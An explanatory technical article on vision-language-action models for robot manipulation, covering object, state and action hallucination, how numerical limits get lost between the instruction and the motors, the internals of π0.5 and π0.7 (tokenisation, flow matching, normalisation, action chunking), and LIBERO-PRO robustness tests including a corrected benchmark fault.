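# Vision-language-action models for robot manipulation: hallucination, numerical constraints and reliability beside people

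## Robot models that turn images and words into motion, and the failures studied here

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images, an instruction in ordinary words and a robot's joint readings, and outputs the robot's next movements. Most VLAs drive robot arms that handle objects on a table, in a kitchen or at a packing station. The first appeared in 2023. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, covers 38 VLAs for manipulation alone.

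Vision-language-action (VLA) models can act as if an object were present when it is not. An arm may reach for a cup that is no longer there, or go through the motions of placing an object on a shelf with its gripper empty. A factory robot that repeats a fixed path without a camera would predictably do the same when a part is missing, but a VLA model does it even when its inputs include an image of the empty table. These models also make errors with numbers, such as a count in the instruction, a clearance of a fraction of a millimetre, or a speed limit near a person.

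### The arm, the demonstrations and the rollout

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motor-driven joints. The end-effector, or hand, is at the free end and is usually a gripper with two parallel jaws. An arm needs at least six independent joints to bring its gripper to any point within reach at any angle. The SO-101, a cheap, open-design arm popular in research, has only five. NVIDIA's *LeRobot* lists them as a base, a shoulder, an elbow and two wrist joints, with the gripper separate. The more expensive Franka Panda has seven, and *SmolVLA* (2025), which presents a small VLA for low-cost hardware, describes the Panda's joint sensing as high-resolution.

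Sensors in the joints measure the current angles, which give the position of the arm but not of the cup. The gripper's reading does give some information about objects, because a gripper that has closed completely has nothing solid between its jaws.

A VLA learns to move mainly by imitation. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a study of robots that handle suture thread, describes the usual arrangement for small arms. A person moves a "leader" arm by hand, a "follower" arm copies its joint positions in real time, and a computer records the follower's motions. Each recording follows the format described in *Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025) and holds the joint angles and commands over time, the camera video and a written description of the task. Training then adjusts the network until its commands resemble the person's when it is given the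 same images, words and joint angles.

Robot datasets are small by the standards of language models. Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) recorded 1,200 demonstrations for *Spa-Bench*, a test of spatial instructions on a real SO-101. The demonstrations last about 5.7 hours in total, or about 17 seconds each. If every grasp in a dataset succeeds, the dataset has no example of what to do after a miss, so some recent models also train on failed attempts labelled as poor.

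A rollout is one attempt at a task: the robot starts from a set scene and acts without human help until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Fourteen successes in 20 rollouts give a rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so a ten-point gap between two models tested this way may be due to chance. Researchers must also define success. Tien-Smith and colleagues count a pen as "to the left of" a block if it ends up within 3 inches of the block and within 45 degrees either side of true left, though the robot never receives those figures.

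### RT-2 and the name

Before 2023, language models in robotics were mostly used for planning. Google's SayCan system (2022) broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "pick up a rag", and other software had to turn each step into motion. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed that second stage by further training existing vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to output movements. They called the result a vision-language-action model.

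The model controls the robot by writing movements as text. Each command consists of eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is over, three give the gripper's displacement, three its rotation and one its opening. The last seven each take one of 256 evenly spaced values, and each value has its own token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. The robot carries out the command, the model gets a fresh image, and the cycle repeats. The team trained the model on a mix of captions and picture questions from the web and demonstrations it had gathered with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen.

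In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 followed instructions that no demonstration had contained. In the best-known example, recounted by the newsletter Understanding AI, the robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had learned her face from web data, but Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that its physical skills stayed within those in the demonstrations. RT-2 was also too slow for smooth control, which calls for about fifty commands a second. Its largest version produced one to three, and its smallest about five. Later VLAs closed most of that gap by producing many commands at once. π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence, computes a full second of motion in 73 milliseconds, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

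### The models in use in late 2026

VLAs remain the most common choice. Most recent ones have three to seven billion parameters, and a newer group with fewer than a billion runs on consumer graphics cards. Physical Intelligence released π0.5 with downloadable weights in 2025, and it has become a standard research model, according to the newsletter Construction Physics. The company has since built a successor, π0.7.

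A world-action model starts from a different kind of network, usually one that generates video. It predicts both the robot's actions and how the scene will look next. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes a common design in which a video model generates a possible future and a second module works out which movements would lead from the present image to the predicted one. The argument for this approach is that a VLA learns physics only from recorded robot actions, while video shows how things slide, tip and fall. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, the drawbacks are that video models are weaker at following language and need a lot of computation to run. DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, needed a 38-fold speed-up to reach about seven cycles a second. After each short run of commands, it replaces its predicted images with real ones so that prediction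 errors do not accumulate.

The two families overlap. π0.7 is a VLA, but a small world model gives it images of what the next intermediate result should look like, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

Since September 2026, a third option has been to have a general-purpose model control the arm directly. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra for text, images and computer work, and roboticists found within days that it could also specify gripper movements. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave it camera images, the arm's readings and a few software tools, and ran more than 2,000 trials. One tool moves the gripper by a specified displacement in metres and rotation, sets its opening and returns new images. Astra handled simple pick-and-place reliably but had trouble with exact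 alignment and with movements that combine rotation and displacement.

Results on the RoboDojo benchmark are similarly uneven. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks Astra above 40 dedicated robot models by average score, but on the precision tasks Astra scored 12.65, while DM0.5, the best dedicated model, scored 24.82. The average weights five task categories equally, and DM0.5 was ahead in three of them. Astra ranks first because of its scores in the other two, especially the "open" category, where it scored 34.36 and DM0.5 scored 2.43.

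Speed is the more basic obstacle. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) needed 250 calls to the model, at almost 40 seconds each, for 30 seconds of simulated walking. They paused the simulation during every call, which is impossible in the real world. The team also tried a hybrid in which Astra corrects the target and π0.5 controls the movement, which is probably the more practical use for now.

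### Three kinds of hallucination

*Object hallucination* means acting as if an object were present when it is not. For example, after someone takes a cup off the table, the robot arm still reaches for the spot where the cup stood and closes its gripper there.

In *state hallucination* the cup is on the table, but the gripper closes just short of it. The arm then lifts, travels to the shelf and opens its gripper over the shelf, as if the grasp had worked. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define this as continuing to act on a robot-object state that the robot has not actually achieved. They distinguish three events:

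- a grasp hallucination, when the gripper closes in free space without touching the target;
- a transport hallucination, when the closed gripper moves on towards the destination without the object;
- a place hallucination, when the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

The failures studied here include an arm continuing to the shelf after its gripper has touched the cup but let it slip. The slip itself is an ordinary error and is not counted.

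*Action hallucination* is a movement that breaks physical or environmental constraints, such as a path to a cup that runs through the shelf in front of it. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) defines a function *f*(*s*, *a*) that equals 1 if carrying out action *a* from physical state *s* respects every relevant constraint, and 0 if it does not, in which case the action is a hallucination. The models studied in the paper turn random noise into movements, so the same scene can produce a valid path on one draw and a hallucinated one on the next. The hallucination rate in a given state is the probability of drawing a hallucinated action.

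One kind can follow another within a single rollout, as when an arm grasps at a removed cup (the first kind) and then moves to the shelf as if carrying it (the second). The third kind is more separate, because an arm that carries nothing across a table breaks no law of physics, and each of its movements would pass Soh and Lim's test. Soh and Lim also use a wider term, *plan hallucination*, for any sequence of actions that breaks a constraint or fails to reach the goal. This covers nearly everything that can go wrong, so it is hard to see what the term adds to "failure". The narrower definitions are more useful because an observer can check them against the positions of the gripper and the object.

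With chatbots, "hallucination" usually means a fluent statement that is false, such as a court case that never took place. A command to turn a robot's elbow by ten degrees is neither true nor false, so it has to be judged against the physical scene: whether the cup is there, whether the gripper holds it, whether the path is free. For the first two kinds, an observer can still come up with a false sentence that would explain the behaviour ("the cup is in the gripper"), but the model need not contain anything like it. A reader can check a false statement before relying on it, whereas a robot carries out a bad command within a fraction of a second unless other software stops it.

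### Where the numbers come from

A numerical constraint is a quantity that the robot's behaviour must satisfy. It can come from four places.

An instruction may contain a numerical constraint. For example, Tien-Smith and colleagues include the task "Leave exactly two objects in the bowl", which a robot fails if it leaves three, even if it moves neatly.

A numerical constraint may come from the geometry of the task. For example, a peg may have only a tenth of a millimetre of clearance in its hole. The person who says "put the peg in the hole" does not mention that figure and may not know it.

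The robot's hardware sets numerical limits on how far and how fast each joint can turn, and on how much torque (turning force) its motor can deliver. Where people are nearby, a safety standard may also limit speed, distance or force. The main such standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218.

A number reaches the model as words only if it is in the instruction. In Kadam and Parsa's notation, a VLA computes π(*A* | *I*, *ℓ*, *q*), the next actions *A* given the images *I*, the instruction *ℓ* and the joint readings *q*. The clearance around a peg is at best a few pixels in *I*. The readings in *q* include the elbow's current angle but not the angle at which it stops. A safety standard appears in none of the three inputs. A model can still learn some of these limits from its demonstrations, since a person who moves a real arm cannot push it past its stops and will tend to move it at a moderate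 pace. The model then tends to stay within those limits in familiar situations, but this tendency is weaker than a rule.

A user could include the missing numbers in the instruction, such as "move the cup, and keep below 250 millimetres a second." This helps only if the model has learned in training to link such phrases to actual speeds. π0.7 has partly learned to do this, because its training data include labels for the speed and quality of each demonstration. A general model such as Astra is better able to understand a written limit, but may still exceed it when moving the robot.

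In practice, engineers put the hard limits in separate software. The controller that Zhou and colleagues used checks every step against the joint constraints and rejects the step for both arms if the command for either is invalid. They note that these checks do not guarantee a collision-free path or a successful grasp. Software that checks each command and changes or blocks those that break a stated limit is called a safety filter when its purpose is to protect people or equipment.

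### Working beside a person

A setting is collaborative when a person and a robot work on something together and the person is within reach of the robot's arm while it moves. Collaboration takes three main forms, which often occur in the same job.

In a shared space, the robot and the person do separate work at the same bench. The person's hands and head are moving obstacles, so a path that was free when the model computed it may be blocked a second later.

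The timing of a handover between a person and a robot depends on both correctly tracking who is holding the object. This makes state hallucination a direct hazard. A robot that wrongly treats a cup as already taken opens its gripper and drops it, while one that wrongly treats the cup as received pulls away with the person still holding it out.

When a person and a robot carry an object together, such as a long board, each push by one reaches the other through the object, and neither can stop or let go without affecting the other. If the robot starts moving a moment before the person is ready, the person feels a jolt in their hands. In free space, the same movement would only look hasty.

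## π0.5: how camera images and an instruction become joint commands

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) built Physical Intelligence's π0.5 for two-armed wheeled robots that tidy kitchens and bedrooms they have never been in. About 400 hours of its training data come from such robots, but in the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples come from other robots, labelled subtasks, and captions and questions on the web. The model can run on a single graphics card with more than 8 GB of memory.

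Suppose one of these robots is in front of a table and someone tells it to put the cup on the shelf. π0.5 computes about a second of motion in a single control cycle.

### Images, words and joint readings as tokens

The backbone of π0.5, its largest part, is PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google. PaliGemma is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of vectors called tokens, so every input first has to become tokens.

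The robot has four cameras, and the part of the model that generates movement uses three of them: one facing forward and one on each wrist. The model receives each image at 224 by 224 pixels and splits it into a 16 by 16 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide. An image encoder converts each of the 256 patches into a token, a vector of 2,048 numbers that also reflects what surrounds the patch. The three images together produce 768 tokens.

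A tokeniser cuts the instruction into words and pieces of words and looks up a vector for each. π0.5 treats the joint readings as text too. It rounds each reading to one of a fixed set of levels and adds the result to the prompt. (Its predecessor π0 passed the unrounded readings through a single linear layer.)

In the full system, the model next writes a subtask such as "pick up the cup", one token at a time, as a chatbot would. If *o* stands for the images and joint readings, *ℓ* for the instruction, *ℓ*′ for the subtask and *A* for the movement, the calculation has two factors:

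π(*A*, *ℓ*′ | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*′) · π(*ℓ*′ | *o*, *ℓ*)

The movement depends on the subtask, not the original instruction, so any detail of the instruction that the subtask leaves out has no further effect on the arm.

The downloadable model does not predict subtasks. Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, the code that accompanies the weights, supports only the part that generates movement. LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, a widely used copy in an open robotics library, also lacks subtask prediction because the company did not release it. Users of these versions feed the instruction straight to the movement generator. This may reduce performance only modestly. When Black and colleagues switched off subtask prediction at run time but kept subtasks in the training data, the model ranked second of the seven variants they compared, ahead of one in which a human expert chose the subtasks. Still,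 tests of the open model do not evaluate the full system in the paper, and this matters most for long jobs with several stages.

### The backbone and the action expert

The backbone has 18 layers, and in each one the tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches a second token's key, the more of the second token's value the layer adds to the first token's vector. The vector for "cup" can thus pick up information from the patches that show the cup. The image, instruction and joint-reading tokens all attend to one another.

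A smaller transformer, the action expert, produces the movement. Like the backbone's language model, it has 18 layers, but its vectors are half as wide (1,024 numbers) and it has about 300 million parameters instead of roughly two billion. Its input is 50 action tokens, one for each future command. These tokens attend to one another and to all the backbone's tokens. The backbone's tokens don't attend to them, so the motion the expert computes doesn't change the backbone's representation of the scene.

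That one-way design saves a lot of time because the backbone runs only once per cycle, and the program stores its keys and values for the expert's ten runs. On a consumer graphics card, π0, whose two transformers have the same dimensions, took 14 milliseconds to encode three images, 32 to run the backbone and 27 for all ten runs of the expert (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024).

π0.5 outputs an action chunk of 50 commands, which covers one second of motion. On the household robots, each command has 18 or 19 numbers. Fourteen set the joints and grippers of the two arms, three set the velocity of the wheeled base, and one or two set the height and position of the torso. The same network has to serve robots with fewer joints, so the team fixed the length of a command and filled the unused places with zeros. *pi05-piper1h-ea*, a user's adaptation of the open model, has 32 places per command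 and uses 14 of them.

### Flow matching

The expert generates the chunk by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step towards a plausible movement.

Training works on points between noise and a recorded action. Take a chunk *A* from a demonstration and a chunk of random noise *ε*, drawn from a normal distribution, and pick a time τ between 0 and 1. The mixture of the two is

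*X*(τ) = τ *A* + (1 − τ) *ε*

At τ = 0 it is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. The straight line from one to the other has a constant velocity, *A* − *ε*. The expert receives the mixture, the time and the observation, and training adjusts its output *v* to reduce the squared error

‖ *v*(*X*(τ), τ, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*) ‖²

(Both papers by Black and colleagues print the target as *ε* − *A*, which is the right sign for a calculation that runs in the opposite direction.)

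Half of the times drawn in training fall below about τ = 0.37, where the mixture is mostly noise. Training for image generators usually concentrates on the middle of the range. Black and colleagues reasoned that a robot's observation narrows down the right action far more than a caption narrows down a picture, so even finding the average action is hard and should get more training.

To produce a new movement, the program draws fresh noise *X*(0) and follows the predicted velocities in small steps, a procedure called Euler integration:

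*X*(τ + δ) = *X*(τ) + δ · *v*(*X*(τ), τ, *o*)

With δ = 0.1, ten steps lead from noise to action.

A one-dimensional example shows why this is worth the trouble. A bottle stands between the gripper and the cup, and in the demonstrations people went round it equally often on the left (*A* = −1) and on the right (*A* = +1). A command of 0 would hit the bottle. The best possible velocity at a point *x* is (*m* − *x*) / (1 − τ), where *m* is the average of the demonstrated actions that could have led to *x*, weighted by how likely each is. Here that average works out as *m* = tanh(τ*x* / (1 − τ)²). Starting from a noise value of 0.30, every second one of the ten steps looks like this:

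| τ | *x* | *m* | velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | | |

At first the two routes cancel out and the value drifts towards the middle. From about τ = 0.4 the right-hand route outweighs the other, and the value ends at +1. A start at −0.30 would have ended at −1. The starting noise therefore determines the route, so the robot can reproduce both habits in the data without averaging them. But a start at exactly 0 never leaves 0, and Soh and Lim's proofs about continuous generators concern starts like this.

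### Other ways to produce an action

The simplest alternative is direct regression, in which the network outputs the command itself and training reduces the difference between that command and the demonstrated one. In the bottle example, squared error is lowest at the average, 0, which hits the bottle. With absolute error, every value from −1 to +1 is equally good when the routes are equally common, so training does not steer the output away from the bottle. Regression works better where the demonstrations agree. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of the open model OpenVLA, uses regression with absolute error and carries out eight commands per run.

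The original OpenVLA (2024) has seven billion parameters and uses RT-2's scheme of 256 tokens, or bins, for each number in a command, which introduces a rounding error. If a command can move the gripper between −5 and +5 centimetres along one axis, each bin is 100 / 256 = 0.39 millimetres wide, and rounding to the centre of a bin changes the command by up to 0.2 millimetres. This is harmless when handling a cup, but it is twice the clearance of a peg with 0.1 millimetres to spare. The error matters more for joint angles. If the bins cover a full turn of 360 degrees, it reaches 0.7 degrees, enough to put a gripper 60 centimetres from the joint 7 millimetres out of place. The model can correct part of the error on the next cycle if it is large enough to see in the new images.

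Binned tokens are also slow to generate, because the backbone has to run once for every token. A chunk of 50 commands, each with 14 numbers for two arms, would take 700 tokens. FAST, a compression method from 2025, reduces this number. It treats the 50 values of each joint as a curve, expresses the curve as a sum of slow and fast oscillations, rounds their strengths and merges common combinations into single tokens. Smooth movements contain little fast oscillation, so they need few tokens, but the rounding can remove small, quick corrections.

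π0.5 uses both FAST and flow matching, at different stages. Black and colleagues trained the backbone on FAST tokens for 280,000 steps, because a network learns faster from tokens than from flow matching. They then added the action expert with random weights and trained for another 80,000 steps, on text prediction and flow matching together. In their tests, the original π0, which used flow matching throughout, followed instructions much less reliably than π0.5, even though the two share most of their design. A variant of π0 with the mixed training came close to π0.5, which suggests that the tokens account for much of the gap.

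Tien-Smith and colleagues describe VLA-0, a model that writes its commands as numbers in ordinary text and so needs neither bins nor an expert. Its precision depends on the number of digits. For example, three digits divide a range of 10 centimetres into steps of a tenth of a millimetre. The backbone again has to run once per token.

How much the action format affects the arm's path is unclear. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and UniVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They compared the gripper paths of two models at a time from the same starting scene, using a measure that allows for differences in timing. The median distance between the paths was 1.2 centimetres when both models succeeded and 3.8 centimetres when only one did. Successful paths from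 different tasks were about 8 centimetres apart. Successful paths were also about as close to the human demonstrations as the demonstrations were to one another. The models also differed in training data and cameras, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the action format. But models that succeed on these tasks seem to end up near the demonstrated path whichever format they use.

### From the chunk to the motors

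The numbers that come out of flow matching are not yet angles. Joints differ in how far they move, and a network learns badly when one number ranges over thousandths and another over whole units. Before training, therefore, the software rescales each dimension of the actions to a common range. π0.5 uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, *q*₁ and *q*₉₉:

*a*′ = 2 (*a* − *q*₁) / (*q*₉₉ − *q*₁) − 1

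If an elbow's commands lie between 0.5 and 1.5 radians in 98% of the data, 0.5 becomes −1, 1.0 becomes 0 and 1.5 becomes +1. After the model runs, the software applies the formula in reverse.

The robot's behaviour depends on the two percentiles as much as on the network's weights. If an operator loads statistics with a range five times too wide, every movement is five times too large. The units also vary between robots. Physical Intelligence's guide *Normalization statistics* lists joint angles in radians for most robots but joint velocities for the Franka arms of the DROID dataset, so the same output may mean a position on one robot and a speed on another.

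A joint that hardly moves in the data can make training unstable. If its percentiles are −0.001 and +0.001 radians, a rare movement of 0.1 radians becomes a value of 100. Physical Intelligence suggests correcting such percentiles by hand.

Someone who adapts π0.5 to a new robot can keep the old statistics or calculate new ones, and the company recommends trying both. One user compared them on a table-clearing task whose demonstrations were about five times slower than the DROID average. The old statistics confined the new movements to a narrow part of the range, which should have reduced precision. According to the model card, *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task*, the predictions were nearly identical, and those with the old statistics were slightly better. The comparison covered only predictions, so a difference could still appear on a physical robot.

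The rescaled commands then go to a PD controller, a short program that drives each joint towards its target. The controller makes the motor push harder the further the joint is from its target, and damps the motion so that the joint does not swing past it. On the household robots, new targets arrive 50 times a second. Black and colleagues added no path planning or collision detection, so if a target lies behind the shelf's edge, the controller pushes the arm against the edge.

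### How long to follow a chunk

A robot doesn't have to carry out all 50 commands in a chunk before the model runs again. The number it carries out is called the execution horizon. π0 used a horizon of 25 on robots that run at 50 commands a second and 16 on robots that run at 20, so a new chunk began every 0.5 or 0.8 seconds.

During that time the arm moves without using new images. If someone takes the cup away just after the cameras capture it, a robot with a horizon of 25 keeps moving towards the empty spot for half a second. At 250 millimetres a second, its gripper travels 125 millimetres in that time. Calculating the next chunk adds roughly 70 milliseconds. A chunk computed too soon can also make the robot start a handover before the person is ready.

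A shorter horizon makes the robot react sooner. In Lin and colleagues' tests, π0.5 carried out only five commands at a time. But each chunk is generated from new noise, so with a bottle in the way, one chunk may start round the left side and the next may head right, making the arm jerk or hesitate in front of the bottle. With a longer horizon, the robot switches between chunks less often.

Temporal ensembling, an older remedy, averages the overlapping predictions for the same moment. Black and colleagues tried it with π0 and found that it worsened performance. They give no reason, but averaging a route to the left of an obstacle with one to the right would cause the collision that flow matching avoids.

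### Where a number can get lost

Suppose the instruction is "hold the cup 5 millimetres above the shelf". The figure has to get through every stage just described.

In the full system, a quantity in the instruction can be lost before it reaches the movement generator, for example if the subtask reads only "move the cup to the shelf". If it does get through, it arrives as a token for the digit 5 and one or more for the unit, and, as with a written speed limit, only training can connect these tokens with a physical quantity. If all demonstrations in similar scenes look alike, the model can fit the data without using the words. Physical Intelligence reports that models trained on such data often ignore the instruction and repeat the usual action.

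The cameras limit what the model can measure. If the forward camera's image is 224 pixels across and covers 60 centimetres of the scene, each pixel covers 2.7 millimetres, so the gap under the cup is less than two pixels high. The gap lies within a patch that spans almost 4 centimetres. A wrist camera close to the shelf gives a better view of the gap, unless the cup is in the way.

Flow matching avoids the rounding of binned commands, though π0.5 still rounds the joint readings it takes as input. Its output has a different kind of error, which can look negligible on the normalised scale used in training. For the elbow, with a range of one radian, an error of 0.02 on that scale amounts to 0.01 radians, or 6 millimetres at a distance of 60 centimetres, which is more than the whole gap. The precision that training achieves depends on how widely the joint moves in the data, not on the tolerance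 of the task.

The last and most general loss comes from the objective. In the notation above, imitation means choosing the network's weights to make

log π(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*)

as large as possible on average over the demonstrations. Flow matching approximates this with its squared error. The formula rewards resemblance to what people did, and it has no term for the shelf. An endpoint 6 millimetres too high costs the same as one 6 millimetres too low, which presses the cup into the wood. Speed works in the same way: if the person moved at 245 millimetres a second, outputs of 235 and 255 are equally wrong, although only one of them breaks a limit of 250.

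The choice of training data can even work against a limit. For the second phase of training, Black and colleagues kept only successful recordings below a certain length. This removes clumsy demonstrations, and presumably slow and careful ones too.

### What π0.7 and later models changed

π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, presented in April, keeps the division into backbone and action expert and enlarges both, to 4 billion and 860 million parameters. It takes images at 448 by 448 pixels, which halves the width of scene per pixel. The gap under the cup is now almost four pixels high. The joint readings again enter through a linear layer, without rounding, and five integration steps replace the ten.

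π0.5 generates its movement without using earlier images. After the gripper has closed, only the current images and gripper reading can show whether it holds the cup. π0.7 can use up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart.

A larger change is that the prompt for each training recording, including failed attempts, states the recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake in the segment. In use, the operator asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues left these labels out, performance fell on all the tasks they tried, including making espresso and folding laundry, with the largest drop in successes per hour.

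The speed label is less useful as a limit than its name suggests because it gives the length of the whole recording in control steps, rounded to the nearest 500. At 50 steps a second, "Speed: 8000" means a task that lasts about 160 seconds, and the labels are 10 seconds apart. A robot could match the label by moving slowly most of the time and very fast near a person. Ai and colleagues also set the label by default to the 15th percentile of recorded lengths, which directs the robot to finish quickly.

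A world model with 14 billion parameters supplies π0.7 with pictures of the next intermediate result. A picture can show how the cup should sit in the gripper, which is hard to describe in a sentence. The system replaces the pictures when the subtask changes or after four seconds. It computes a new chunk every 15 or 25 commands, so on a 50-hertz robot eight or more chunks can rely on the same picture.

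π0.7 uses real-time chunking to smooth the joins between chunks. The program starts calculating the next chunk while the arm is still executing the current one, and gives the model the commands that will run in the meantime. The new chunk has to continue from those commands, which makes a sudden switch from left to right less likely. Training covers delays of up to 12 commands, or 240 milliseconds. The arm no longer has to wait for the calculation, but the commands already under way cannot reflect the newest image, so the method improves smoothness more than reaction time.

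Other recent models use the same general design. MolmoAct2 joins a vision-language model to a flow-matching expert, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 uses a diffusion transformer, which also refines noise into movement commands. π0.7 still sends its commands to a simple PD controller.

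## LIBERO-PRO: reaching for an object that is not there

Most VLA developers report results on LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark of 130 simulated tabletop tasks. They usually test on four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the arm puts a black bowl on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its position, such as next to a ramekin. In the Object suite, the arm puts groceries in a basket. The tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. Tasks in the Long suite have several steps.

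Developers train a model on 50 demonstrations of each task, then test it on the same tasks with the same objects and instructions. Only the starting positions vary, and the regions in which objects can start are 2 to 5 centimetres wide, according to *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026). π0.5 succeeds in about 97% of rollouts under these conditions. A model could reach that score by reproducing the demonstrated movement for each task with small corrections.

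In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this by altering the benchmark in five ways. They changed the colour, texture or size of objects, moved objects to new positions, reworded instructions, asked for a different target or goal, and changed the background and lighting. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 rollouts per task. All three models had success rates above 90% on the original benchmark. With objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%, and the best result for π0.5 was 38%, on the Goal suite.

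### The missing salad dressing

One task in the Object suite is "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm went to where the bottle usually stands and closed its gripper on air. They also restored the bottle and changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

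The removal test is the clearest case of object hallucination. In the soup example, the arm grasps a real object, but the wrong one. In the nonsense test, the usual target is present, but the link between the words and the movement fails. Zhou and colleagues present all three as illustrated examples and give no failure rates.

### A fault in the benchmark

LIBERO-PRO's released code had a fault that affects some of its results. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the code took the instruction from a file name that still had the original wording. In the tests with a new target, the model therefore received the old instruction while the simulator scored the new task, so a model that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. In the tests with reworded instructions, the model never received the new wording, so those tests don't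 show whether it tolerates rewording.

Chen and colleagues corrected the fault and tested π0.5 again, with 500 rollouts for each figure in this table (success in per cent):

| Suite | Unchanged | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | New target or goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
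| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

π0.5 does better here than the original paper suggested, but it still loses at least 42 points in every suite when the required movement changes. GR00T N1.7 does worse, with at most 2.2% when objects swap positions. The altered tasks are feasible. A scripted program with access to exact object positions completed 90 of 100 rollouts in the Object suite with new targets, where π0.5 managed 11%.

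The fault does not affect the soup and removal tests, which kept the original instruction. It could undermine the nonsense test, because the model may never have received the nonsense if the string went through the same code. Later experiments by Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, give more reliable evidence. When they replaced instructions with unrelated sentences, π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of rollouts in the Object suite, where each scene has one usual task, but in only 11.7% in the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene.

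Models also differ in how often they ignore a changed instruction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gave models an instruction that came from another task in the Object suite but could be carried out in the scene. OpenVLA-OFT did the scene's original task anyway in 96% of rollouts, while the older OpenVLA did so in 2%.

### Retrieving a demonstrated trajectory

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to memorised movements. Chen and colleagues make this more precise by distinguishing two kinds of policy. A grounded policy locates the named object in the current scene and moves to it. A lookup policy finds the training instruction most similar to the current one, *k*(*ℓ*), and produces the kind of movement that was paired with it in training.

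Imitation learning cannot tell the two apart if each instruction in the data comes with only one narrow family of movements. In the notation used for flow matching above, the best velocity is the average of *A* − *ε* over the demonstrations that fit the inputs, and on such data

E[*A* − *ε* | *X*(τ), τ, *o*, *ℓ*] ≈ E[*A* − *ε* | *X*(τ), τ, *k*(*ℓ*)]

The images, which are part of *o*, do not appear on the right-hand side. A network can reach almost the lowest possible loss while using them only for small corrections.

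Chen and colleagues labelled 381 rollouts of π0.5 by hand to see what the failures look like when the scene or the instruction is changed. The arm followed the movement from the original task in 52% of rollouts, the movement from another demonstrated task in 15%, and a mixture in about 1%. It did what the changed task required, or nearly did, in 27%, and moved incoherently in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the rollouts and agreed in 91% of cases on whether the arm had followed a familiar movement. The team chose the changes to probe for this failure, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary use.

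One small test rules out the simplest form of the explanation, in which the arm replays a fixed path. The experimenters swapped the named object with another one, then moved that wrong object by 10 centimetres. In all nine rollouts, the arm went to the wrong object in its new position, so camera input was clearly guiding the reach. This may also be why an arm grasps at air when the bottle is gone, since the model has already set a place to grasp and there is no object there to correct towards.

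### Where the explanations disagree

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, argue that the stored movements are tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. They recorded a model's internal activations during one task, then inserted them into two late layers of its action expert while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. By their measure, π0.5 followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

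They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, after moving the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed on nothing. Without the inserted activations, the same arm went to the displaced object. The insertion overwrites what the late layers would have computed from the current images, so the arm would be expected to go to the old position. The result therefore need not contradict the nine rollouts in which π0.5 tracked a displaced object. The experiment shows that these layers hold coordinates, but not whether the coordinates stay fixed when the model runs normally. Chen and colleagues' test is better evidence on that question, although it is small.

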